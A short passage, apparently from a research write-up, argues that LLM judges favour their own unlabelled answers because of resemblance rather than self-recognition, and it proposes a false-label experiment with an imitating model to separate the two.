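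For unlabelled answers, resemblance is the better-supported explanation because it also explains why judges sometimes favour text they did not write. Recognition may add to the preference, particularly in strong models, but no experiment here changes recognition without also changing the judge's familiarity with the text. An experiment could do this by showing a judge its own unaltered answers with false labels, alongside equally good answers from a model trained to imitate it. If the judge favoured its own text and the imitation equally under every label, resemblance would be enough to explain the preference.
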